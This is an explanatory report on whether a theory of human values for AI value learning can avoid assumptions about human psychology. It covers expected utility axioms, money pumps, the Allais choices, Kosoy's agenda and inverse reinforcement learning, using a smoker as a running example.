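# Can a theory of values for AI avoid assumptions about human psychology?

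## What a theory of values must do, and what it may assume about minds

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system works out what people value, mostly from what they do and say, and then acts on what it has learned. To do this, the system needs some account of what values are. Some proposed accounts apply to any possible mind, while others depend on human psychology, the brain, or human evolution.

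If a person who smokes a pack a day tells an AI assistant that they want to stop, the same behavior and statements could fit several accounts of their values. They may value their health and smoke because they are addicted to nicotine, in which case the assistant should help them quit. They may value smoking and talk of stopping only because people expect it of them. They may value both, and then somebody has to decide how much each counts. Or they might want to stop every morning and no longer want to by evening. Most people would lean towards addiction as the explanation because they know something about nicotine and human bodies. An assistant with no theory of human beings would have to choose between these explanations some other way, or act without choosing.

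### The parts of value learning

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, survey 22 authors up to the beginning of 2019. They split alignment by value learning into three elements: an account of what human values are, a procedure for learning them, and a way of presenting the result to the AI as its goals. These elements depend on one another. If the smoker's values are whatever their choices reveal, the learning procedure tracks purchases, and the AI receives a ranking of options. If values are feelings, the procedure has to measure them from faces, questionnaires or brain scans, and the AI receives a record of what feels good and bad to the smoker.

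Some proposals make the account of values part of the procedure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described an AI that estimates how highly a human would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This design replaces a separate account of values with approval, which is much easier to measure. The smoker's assistant would offer a nicotine patch or a lighter, whichever the smoker would rate higher on reflection.

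Kaj Sotala, another of the researchers in the survey, listed criteria for a theory of values. It should be testable, psychologically realistic and compatible with existing theories. It should allow for differences between individuals, internal conflict, desires about one's own desires, and changes in values. It should also provide a way to extend a person's existing values to new situations. The smoker's case involves most of these criteria, including a desire about a desire, which is wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. Requiring psychological realism favours theories of the human mind, but the other criteria could be used to test a theory of any being's values, human or not.

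### Any mind, or the human mind

Turchin and Denkenberger sort the theories partly by this difference in scope. In this report, a mind-general theory is one that applies to any possible mind and takes nothing from human psychology or neurophysiology. A human-centred theory depends on some theory of how human minds, brains or emotions work. The proposal by Can Eren Sezener is mind-general. It treats values as a reward function of any complexity, and the learner looks for the simplest pair of programs, one for the agent and one for its rewards, that would produce the behaviour it has observed. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay's proposal is human-centred, or at least mammal-centred, because it starts from emotional systems that humans share with other mammals.

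Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the general theories require a great deal of computation and may contain hidden assumptions about human minds, such as their stability, unity and consistency. If the reviewers are right, a theory can contain psychological claims without drawing on psychology.

The survey uses two other scales that are easy to confuse with this one. The first runs from internalist theories, which treat values as something real inside the head that behaviour only partly expresses, to behaviourist theories, which treat values as something that appears only in behaviour, such as choice or approval. The second runs from simple to complex and measures how long a description of the values would be, regardless of the length of the theory. The view that people want only survival and reproduction, or only pleasure, is at the simple end, and the view that values are a web of associations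 between every concept a person has and the rewards they have received is at the complex end.

A theory's position on either scale does not determine whether it is general. Gordon Worley, for instance, is an internalist because he ties values to conscious experience and doubts that behaviour could ever fully reveal them. Yet he also thinks that values have a universal structure, and this view does not limit that structure to humans. The pleasure theory and the web of associations are at opposite ends of the complexity scale, but a person could hold either as a claim about humans only.

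### Preferences, utilities, rewards and policies

Most of the general theories use a few terms from economics and machine learning. A *preference* is a comparison: the smoker prefers quitting to cutting down if they would rather quit. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes score higher. It also ranks gambles, by their expected number. Say that quitting scores 10 for the smoker, cutting down scores 6, and carrying on as before scores 0. A clinic offers a course that works half the time and otherwise leaves people smoking as before. Its expected utility is

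0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

so the smoker would rather be sure of cutting down. Had cutting down scored 4, they would have taken the course, although the order of the three outcomes is the same. The sizes of the numbers carry information about how much risk the person will accept for what they want.

Machine learning researchers represent a goal with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each state. Suppose there are two states, at the desk and on the porch, and two actions, smoking and refraining. Smoking earns 1 on the porch and −1 at the desk, and refraining earns 0 in either place. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in every state. The policy that earns the most reward here is to smoke on the porch and refrain at the desk.

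If smoking instead earns −1 in both places and the person gives in to temptation whenever they step outside, the policy stays the same, but the porch cigarette is now a lapse rather than something they want. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proved that observing behaviour cannot settle which description is correct. Turchin and Denkenberger see a wider problem in how people rather arbitrarily call one part of the mind its "values", which others ought to preserve, and the rest "biases", "policy" or "knowledge", which others may change freely.

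### Form and content

"Values are a utility function" is a claim about the form of values. It doesn't specify their content, such as whether health ranks above cigarettes or whether pain matters at all. A theory can be general about either form or content and still be specific to humans about the other.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, conjectures that a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality holds for any agent, and that human values become well defined within it once we point to the humans. She compares human values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody has decided exactly which particles belong to the sun.

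She expects the form to be general for two reasons. First, values go together with intelligence, so if intelligence is a natural concept, values should be one too. Second, we can easily imagine aliens who build an AI and face the same problem of getting it to share their values, which would make little sense if only humans had values. The alien example supports the view that the concept is shared, but it gives less support to the conjecture that the concept has a simple mathematical form, because we can just as easily imagine aliens falling ill, and nobody concludes from this that illness has a short mathematical theory.

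Sotala's own theory, by contrast, takes its form from human psychology but leaves its content open. He proposes that values are concepts people have come to associate with past rewards, and that the feelings attached to those concepts may encode part of their worth. In principle, a person could come to value nearly anything this way. Showing that a theory's content is human therefore does not show that its form is, or vice versa. The hidden assumptions Turchin and Denkenberger have in mind are about form.

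### Three assumptions

*Stability* is the assumption that an agent's values stay the same over time and across situations. A smoker violates it if he ranks quitting above smoking in January and smoking above quitting in February, with nothing else changed, but not if he cuts down because the price doubles, since the same values can recommend different actions at different prices. Alexandra Surdina, one of the authors in the survey, found a similar instability in moral judgement, where people's verdicts changed even when outside conditions did not. Sezener points out that most methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour assume that function is fixed. He thinks this is reasonable for teaching a robot to grasp an object, but unrealistic for high-level human values.

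*Unity* is the assumption that an agent has one set of values rather than several competing sets. A person who lights a cigarette while sincerely wishing they were not would count against it. The two rankings conflict at the same moment, so this is different from instability, in which a person's ranking changes over time. A defender of unity can answer that the person has a single set of values that includes both health and pleasure, and that pleasure narrowly outweighed health. That is a good explanation of someone hesitating between two desserts, but it is less convincing for someone who pays a friend to lock their cigarettes away and then tries to pick the lock.

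*Consistency* is the assumption that an agent's preferences do not contradict one another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea violates it, and no utility function can represent these preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. In a less artificial example from Armstrong, a man wants not to live past a hundred, but every year he also wants to be alive the year after, and he can predict that he will want this for as long as he lives. At a hundred he will want to reach a hundred and one, so he cannot satisfy both wishes. Both are stable, which shows that an agent can be stable and inconsistent.

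An account on which each person has one fixed utility function makes all three assumptions: there is one function, it does not change, and numbers can represent it. Sotala complains, among other things, that this account handles internal conflict badly and does not model values that change. Some writers conclude that humans have no values in the sense the account requires. A theorist who wants to keep the account can instead let the function score whole life histories, so that wanting to quit smoking in January and to smoke in February counts as one complicated preference. The account then fits the smoker, but only by becoming so loose that it fits almost anything else.

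### Martians and vending machines

Philosophers of mind had faced this difficulty decades earlier, over mental states in general. Their dispute began with the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, so that pain, for example, is a particular kind of neural activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory seems to entail that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our sensations, beliefs or desires, however similar their behaviour and inner organisation. The main alternative was functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. In a toy version, pain is the state that skin damage produces and that leads to worry and a cry of "ouch".

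The philosopher David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, defines mental states by their typical causes and effects, which he takes from folk psychology, the shared everyday understanding by which people predict one another. "Pain" then means whatever state typically plays the pain role, and different physical states may play it in different creatures. In a 1980 essay, he had imagined a Martian with a hydraulic mind that feels pain as we do, though its pain is the inflation of cavities in its feet. Lewis expects that pain could also be a different physical state in space aliens and artificial intelligences. A theory of values on this pattern would specify the role that valuing plays in a mind and leave science to find out which physical states play it, whether in neurons, hydraulics or silicon.

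In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block named the two ways such a theory can go wrong. A theory is *chauvinist* if it denies mental properties to systems that have them, as the identity theory does with the Martian, and *liberal* if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them. Block thinks functionalists avoid one fault only by committing the other.

One of Block's illustrations is a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. When it is waiting for a full payment, a dime gets a Coke, and a nickel gets nothing but moves the machine into a half-paid state. In that state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin resets the machine. On a crude functionalism, the waiting state would be a desire for a dime and the half-paid state a desire for a nickel. Block says that no functionalist believes this of a Coke machine, but that functionalists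 make the analogous claim about far more complicated systems. The example also applies to reward functions. If a reward function gives 1 for each move that the machine's state table prescribes and 0 for any other, the machine's policy earns the highest possible reward. So if having values means maximising some reward function, the machine has values. The same method would also turn the smoker's habit, and every slip they make, into values.

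The obvious remedy is to require more detail. Block objects that if the detail comes from human psychology, the theory becomes chauvinist, because a Martian may work differently inside and still believe and want things. He grants that a "universal psychology" covering every creature with a mind would solve the problem if it were possible. But investigators would have to decide which creatures have minds before studying what those creatures have in common, and that decision seems to require the theory the study was meant to produce. They could start from intuitive cases, as other sciences have done, but the result would then depend somewhat on which organisms they discovered first, and it would remain undecided whether many other possible creatures have minds.

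Another problem is how to describe a mind's inputs and outputs. Defining outputs as movements of arms and legs would exclude a snake-like creature with a mind, and defining them as neural signals would exclude machines. If the description requires only that there be some inputs and outputs, a rich man could in principle rearrange Bolivia's economy until its flows of money had the same structure as his own mind, and the economy would then count as a thinker. Block takes it as given that the economy could not be one. He also imagines a burn victim who can communicate only by modulating their brain waves in Morse code. The victim's brain is then part of the output device, so if minds can run on endlessly varied hardware, their outputs can be endlessly varied too. Block doubts that any description can be specific enough to exclude the economy and general enough to include every mind, though he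 claims only to shift the burden of proof, not to offer a refutation. A system that infers values from actions faces a practical version of this problem because it needs to identify which events are actions.

Chauvinism could matter for an AI that is meant to serve people, even if there are no Martians to serve. Lewis allows that the states playing a given role may vary between species and even within humanity, so a theory built on the typical human brain could misread an atypical human and would probably misread animals. Liberalism is the more immediate danger, because a theory that finds values in everything gives the assistant no reason to treat the smoker's wish to stop differently from their craving.

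To avoid liberalism, Lewis himself builds some rationality into what beliefs and desires are. He holds that folk psychology requires a creature's behaviour to tend to serve its desires according to its beliefs. It also sets rough limits on what a creature can want for its own sake, which he thinks exclude, for example, a basic desire for a saucer of mud. The first requirement is general in form, but the second restricts the content of desires, and a Martian might not draw the limits in the same place.

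Lewis requires only imperfect, near-enough rationality, with good reason. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels review the experimental psychology of reasoning and find that the competing schools agree that people make systematic errors but also reason well across a fairly wide range of cases. A theory that required perfect rationality for belief would imply that human beings never believe anything. Similarly, a theory that required full consistency for having values would exclude the people whose values the AI is supposed to learn, while one that required only modest consistency would include them.

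Smithies and colleagues think even the modest requirement is chauvinist. They start from Capgras delusion, in which a patient is convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Some of these patients live contentedly with the supposed impostor, but they assert the delusion with every sign of sincerity, and it is natural to say that they believe it. Smithies and colleagues then imagine removing whatever rational role the belief still plays in speech, action and inference, leaving only the feeling of conviction. They extend this to all of a person's beliefs, and then to a whole community. They find no point at which belief disappears, and they say that the concept of desire requires no minimum of rationality either.

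The argument depends on whether a feeling of conviction is enough for belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing also involves being disposed to act and reason in certain ways, and that when most of those dispositions are missing, there may be no fact about what the person believes. The same question arises about wanting. Suppose the smoker sincerely wishes to stop, but the wish has never kept them from smoking a cigarette. If the feeling is enough, the wish is one of their values, and an assistant that learned only from their smoking would never find it.

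## Expected utility theory as an account of any agent's values

The smoker's scores of 10, 6 and 0 in the example above were made up. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such scores can be derived from an agent's preferences alone, if those preferences obey a few axioms. Much alignment research builds on this idea. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the dominant practice in the field is to assume that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences.

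### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery that assigns that outcome a probability of 1. Let X ≽ Y mean that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y that it strictly prefers X. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise.

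- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, and if both hold it is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better. For any p above 0, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

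If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)],

where E is the average weighted by probability. The agent then acts as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

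We can find the smoker's utilities by setting quitting at 1 and carrying on as before at 0, then finding the success rate at which the clinic's course and cutting down for certain would be equally good to the smoker. If that rate is 60%, cutting down has a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Multiplying these utilities by ten gives the earlier scores.

The theorem does not refer to neurons, pleasure or evolution. Lewis's hydraulic Martian could satisfy its axioms, and so could a company or a chess program. The axioms also do not restrict what an agent may want, so an agent that wanted only saucers of mud could satisfy them too. This makes the theorem look like an ideal basis for a mind-general theory.

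However, the notation already includes two assumptions from the previous section, unity and stability, because each agent has a single preference relation ≽ that doesn't vary with time. The axioms add consistency. Whether the theorem covers any possible mind therefore depends on whether every mind, or at least every mind intelligent enough to matter, must obey the axioms.

### What a money pump proves

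The best-known argument that an agent's preferences must not be cyclic is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one they prefer. They start with A and $100. A trader offers them C in exchange for A and a dollar. They accept, and now have C and $99. They pay another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves them with A and $97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, they have A and $1.

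They have lost $99 for nothing, and they would agree that this is worse than where they started. So cyclic preferences, combined with a habit of accepting every attractive swap, can lead to a certain loss. The habit matters because a victim who plans ahead can sometimes avoid the loss. Suppose the trader has only these three swaps to offer and will leave at the first refusal, and the victim knows it. The victim can see that if they ever hold B, they will pay to get A. So when they hold C, going on means ending with A and $97, while stopping means keeping C and $99. They prefer C to A anyway, so they stop after one swap, having paid a dollar for something they like better. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to catch agents who plan ahead, but these need further premises about how such agents plan.

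The money pump also doesn't show which preference is the mistake. Dropping the preference for C over A leaves the ranking A, B, C. Dropping A over B leaves B, C, A, and dropping B over C leaves C, A, B. Each change stops the losses but puts a different item at the top. An assistant that wanted to serve this person's "real" values would have to choose one of these rankings, and the axioms don't determine which.

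In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends arguments of this general kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds the case for continuity weaker. He concludes that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms, whereas people in AI safety have usually wanted to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

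In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects to how AI safety researchers have argued for that prediction. For about fifteen years they have cited "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies worse than others it could have chosen. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did prove a theorem, but it takes the axioms as premises and isn't about losing money. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms, but Thornley points out that they need substantive assumptions, which might well be false.

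His main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a lawyer (A) and a job as a musician (B). If the lawyer's salary drops by a thousand dollars (A−), they still have no preference between that job and B, though they prefer A to A−. Their preferences therefore have a gap, because if they were indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, transitivity would make them indifferent between A and A−. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some human values may be incommensurable in this way, and that utility functions leave out this possibility.

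A trader can try to exploit the gap. Since the person doesn't mind either swap, they trade A for B and then B for A−, which leaves them a thousand dollars worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows it may swap A for B but will then refuse A−, so they avoid the loss without ever acting against a preference.

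One reply is that a trader can choose whichever swaps complete a money pump, because an agent with no preference between two options won't object to swapping one for the other. This works against an agent that accepts any swap it doesn't mind, but not against one that follows Thornley's policy. A better reply is that the policy is itself a preference. If the agent will always choose B over A− from now on, it is hard to say what it means for the agent to lack a preference between them.

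A behaviourist, who identifies preferences with dispositions to choose, sees very little difference between having complete preferences and having incomplete ones with a policy of refusing A− after giving up A. An internalist can answer that the person feels as torn between law and music as before and has merely adopted a rule about trading. The policy also poses a problem for the behaviourist, because it depends on history. The same person might have accepted A− if they had started with B and never had the chance of A. No strict ranking of B and A− produces both choices, unless "A−, having given up A" counts as a different outcome from plain "A−".

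So an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences, and Thornley's logical point holds. This point also affects the other axioms. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a reader's notes on Gustafsson's book, says that his pumps for transitivity and independence presuppose complete preferences. Some proposals for AI systems that let people shut them down rely on incomplete preferences, according to the same notes. If those proposals work, designers may have a reason to build agents that the theorem doesn't apply to.

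### The Allais choices

People also have definite preferences that no utility function over the prizes can reproduce. The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic example in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 1B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
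| Option 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Offered 1A or 1B, many people take the certain million. Offered 2A or 2B, the same people often take 2B, because a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one. If they maximise expected utility, the first choice means that

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

The second choice means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

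These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. As the table shows, the two options in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so by independence those tickets shouldn't affect the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical. Someone who chooses this way needn't have any gaps or cycles in their preferences, so the theorem requires more consistency than not contradicting oneself in the everyday sense.

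The pattern is common. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 61% of 72 people made the pair of choices that violates independence when given a version with smaller sums. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky had tested whether people stop making these choices once they understand the axiom. They gave students the Allais choices, showed them written arguments for and against the axiom, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom violated it again.

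This is a problem for Kosoy, whose conjecture the previous section introduced. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she finds the evidence that humans have no utility function deeply unconvincing. She suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour doesn't replicate. She also argues that once people learn about their irrational behaviour, they recognise it as irrational and change it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She thinks such behaviour reflects limited computing power, limited information or noise, and is weak evidence of what people want.

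The replication evidence is mostly against her. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the questions from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated, with somewhat smaller effects. Her second argument fits some people. The statistician Leonard Savage, who proved a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's that also derives the agent's probabilities, at first chose as Allais predicted, then reversed one of his choices when he saw the conflict. But the argument doesn't fit most of Slovic and Tversky's violators, who read the case against their choices and weren't persuaded. That study was small, its subjects were students, and the prizes were hypothetical. Still, an AI that corrected these people's choices would rely on its designers' view of rationality rather than the people's own.

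In her stronger defence, Kosoy treats the theorem as one piece of evidence and gives more weight to the game theory, control theory and learning theory that expected utility has made possible. This defence doesn't require the axioms to be beyond dispute. She thinks critics should produce a better alternative or a concrete problem that the theory can't solve. That is a fair standard for a tool, but meeting it doesn't establish that expected utility theory describes the values of the people in the experiments.

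### Describing outcomes finely enough

A defender of expected utility can also say that the derivation describes the outcomes too crudely. In option 1B, ticket 1 leaves a person with nothing after they have turned down a certain million, and they may blame themselves for years. In option 2B, it leaves them with nothing after a gamble they would probably have lost anyway. Let plain nothing have a utility of 0, a million 10, five million 12, and nothing with self-reproach −20. Option 1A is then worth 10, and option 1B is worth

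0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 12 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.9.

Option 2A is worth 1.1 and option 2B 1.2. The Allais chooser maximises expected utility after all.

That is a believable story about many people, but the same move works for any behaviour. The money pump's victim could value "C when the alternative was A", "B when the alternative was C" and "A when the alternative was B", in which case each trade is worth the dollar it costs. Kosoy herself notes that if outcomes are whole histories, then for any policy one can write a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, which is how Block's vending machine was given values.

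To stop this, we have to restrict how outcomes can be described. The philosopher John Broome has proposed treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. This rule allows self-reproach to count as a difference and perhaps excludes "A when the alternative was B", but only because we have judged what it is reasonable to care about. We can make that judgement for humans because we know what regret is like, but for a Martian we would be guessing.

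*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) uses a restriction that assumes less about psychology. In its setting, each action leads to exactly one next state, and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. Suppose that at the last step an agent in one of two states can stay there or move to the other, and it always moves. It chooses the second state when it starts in the first, and the first when it starts in the second, so it can only be indifferent between them. The restriction makes the account more informative, because the agent's behavior now rules out a strict preference for either state. But an agent that enjoys moving would behave the same way, and the restriction excludes that agent by assumption.

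Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments still give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directedness. She may well be right about agents that already care about a fairly narrow range of outcomes, because such agents can notice that they are wasting resources. But what counts as waste depends on what the agent cares about, so an observer can't infer the agent's values from this pressure.

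### Kosoy's conjecture

Kosoy hopes to keep the generality of expected utility theory while dropping its assumption of perfect agents. Her argument from aliens who face their own alignment problem supports the idea that creatures unlike us can have values. She also gives two arguments that humans have values. The first, quoted by Turchin and Denkenberger, is that denying that values exist amounts to nihilism, which would leave nobody with a reason to do anything, including save themselves from a murderous AI. The second, from 2023, is that words such as "aligned" and "safe" make sense only within a model in which we have more or less well-defined values, so anyone who asks which AI to build has already adopted that model.

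Both arguments support the claim that people have values of some kind, but not that those values have the form of a utility function, or any simple form. A person who has gaps in their preferences, or who makes the Allais choices, still has plenty of reasons to avoid a murderous AI.

Her comparison with the sun's centre of mass is more informative because it suggests what success would look like. Astronomers can ignore which particles belong to the sun because every sensible answer puts the centre in almost the same place. Similarly, human values would be well defined if every sensible way of repairing them gave almost the same result. The person with cyclic preferences is a small counterexample, since the three repairs lead to different recommendations. Kosoy expects any remaining ambiguity to have no substantial moral significance, but that is part of what her theory would need to show.

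Kosoy's early sketch of the theory allows an agent three kinds of flaw: it may be unable to form some models of the world, its behaviour may contain random noise, and certain events may make it permanently lose its rationality or its original values, as long as this rarely happens when the agent is left to itself. The last condition is a mild stability assumption, and it makes values depend partly on the agent's surroundings. Kosoy imagines aliens in a universe with different physics who receive a complete emulation of a human brain. She thinks they could not work out its values, because different environments would reprogram it in different ways.

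In response to Sotala's complaint that utility functions handle internal conflict badly, she openly starts by treating humans as unitary agents and would complicate the model only if it proves inadequate. She thinks that several agents within one person might cooperate well enough to behave as one.

### How far the mathematics has come

To make the conjecture precise, Kosoy needs a way to tell a real goal from a contrived one. Her 2023 proposal scores how agent-like a policy π is:

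g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min K(π′) − K(U, ζ) ].

Here U is a candidate utility function, ζ is a candidate set of prior beliefs, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that describes x. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π, as judged by U and ζ. A policy gets a high score if some goal is short to describe and the policy's performance on it is hard to match.

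Suppose a game-playing policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the goal of winning and the prior together take 200, and no policy under 900 bits plays as well. Reading the policy as an attempt to win then scores 900 − 200 = 700. The contrived goal of "doing exactly what this policy does" and the shortest policy that achieves it each take about 1,000 bits, so that reading scores roughly 0. The vending machine's made-up reward function fails for the same reason. The measure assumes nothing about human psychology, but it assumes that real goals have short descriptions relative to the behaviour they explain.

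A commenter on Kosoy's article pointed out that explicit optimisers can have very short descriptions. With unlimited computing time, a program could contain the 200-bit goal and, say, 100 bits of instructions for trying every option. This 300-bit policy would play as well as any other, so reading a policy as an attempt to win could never score more than 100. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem, regarded the measure as a toy, and expected a realistic version to count computing time as well.

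Another objection is central to value learning. Kosoy had conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, given the same prior, then the two functions are essentially equivalent. A reader asked what would happen if someone slightly changed the value of a position that the agent never reaches. Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture obviously false as stated, and suggested repairs. Her alignment proposal has an AI infer the user's utility function and pursue it much better than the user could. That would take the AI into situations the user has never reached, where the choice between two such functions could matter most.

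Another part of the programme concerns what values can refer to. People care about things they never observe, such as how many others have malaria, so Kosoy developed a framework in which values concern the computations that the universe runs. In its original form, an agent could not place negative value on the running of a computation, a constraint she calls bizarre. The framework was meant for any agent, but it could not express the values of someone who wanted a simulated mind not to suffer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without the constraint.

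Progress has been gradual, and the group is small. It consisted of Kosoy and Alex Appel when Kosoy unsuccessfully sought funding for a third researcher in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The newest result, from October 2026, settles part of a question on her 2023 list about how much computation an agent needs to learn about a world too complicated for it to model fully. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner that repeatedly picks an option and sees an outcome. Each of its hypotheses describes the world only partly, giving a set of possible probability distributions for each option, and an adversary may choose any distribution in the set. The learner's regret is the gap between its total reward and the reward it could have guaranteed itself had it known the true hypothesis.

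For one class of problems, in which rewards and constraints are linear, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Over a hundred times as many rounds, total regret grows only about tenfold, so average regret per round falls to about a tenth. Several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak call the work a small step towards solving alignment. Their learner is given the reward function at the start, so it never has to learn what anyone values.

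## Inferring values from behaviour without assumptions about the agent

Kosoy and Pathak's learner knows its reward function from the start, but nobody can give an AI a human's reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

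A program that copied a driver's turns would be useless on roads the driver had never used. If it knew how the driver weighs time against hills and traffic, it could plan a route there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what is, to their knowledge, the largest published use of the method. Researchers fitted a model of travellers' preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists independently developed very similar mathematics, which they use to predict how people would respond to policies with no close precedent, such as a much lower tax on new cars in Denmark.

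Both fields assume that people choose so as to maximise expected reward, apart from random disturbances. Even then, behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Doubling every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, but that only changes the unit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a subtler ambiguity, in which even expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Suppose the smoker from the earlier examples gains 5 extra points on stepping onto the porch and loses 5 on leaving it. If we ignore discounting of future rewards, the points cancel on every round trip, so the smoker has no reason to go out more often.

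The gap widens when the person is still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a system that recommends films to a viewer who is still trying out genres. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the system can do well at finding the viewer's favourite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. But no algorithm can be sure of learning how much they like everything else. Suppose instead that the viewer's choices settle into noisy rationality, a model in which people pick better options more often according to a fixed formula. This extra assumption about the viewer's mistakes lets the system estimate the size of each preference from how often the viewer picks each option.

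### The simplest pair of programs

Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, objected that inverse reinforcement learning methods usually require an unchanging environment that the agent can fully observe, and an agent that behaves optimally or nearly so. To avoid most such assumptions, he proposed searching for the simplest pair of programs, one for the agent and one for its rewards. As Turchin and Denkenberger describe it, the framework relies on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. The learner considers every pair that would have produced the observations and halves a pair's weight for each additional bit of length.

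One way to explain the moves of a chess player who often loses is that the player wants to win and looks three moves ahead. This explanation is much shorter than a list of all the moves the player has made, and it also predicts the next game. It separates what the player wants from what the player is bad at, without using any fact about human beings. If looking for short explanations worked in general, the same procedure could find the values of a person, an alien or a chess program.

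Turchin and Denkenberger point out that no computer can carry out the full procedure, and that the framework ignores contradictions within the person, which amounts to assuming that the person is unified. They also note that the results depend heavily on the assumption of simplicity. A practical version could approximate the calculation, but only if simplicity is the right guide.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

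Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it isn't. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. To keep the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows the whole policy, so it can already predict what the person would do in every situation. It only has to split the policy into the planner p and the reward function R.

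Take a person who always picks cake over salad. At least four explanations fit:

| How the person chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What an assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Tries to take the better option but gives in to sweets | 0 | 1 | Salad |

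All four predict the same behaviour at every meal, so watching more meals can't distinguish them. Some of the usual ambiguities in IRL disappear if an observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments, but this one remains because the policy already covers every environment.

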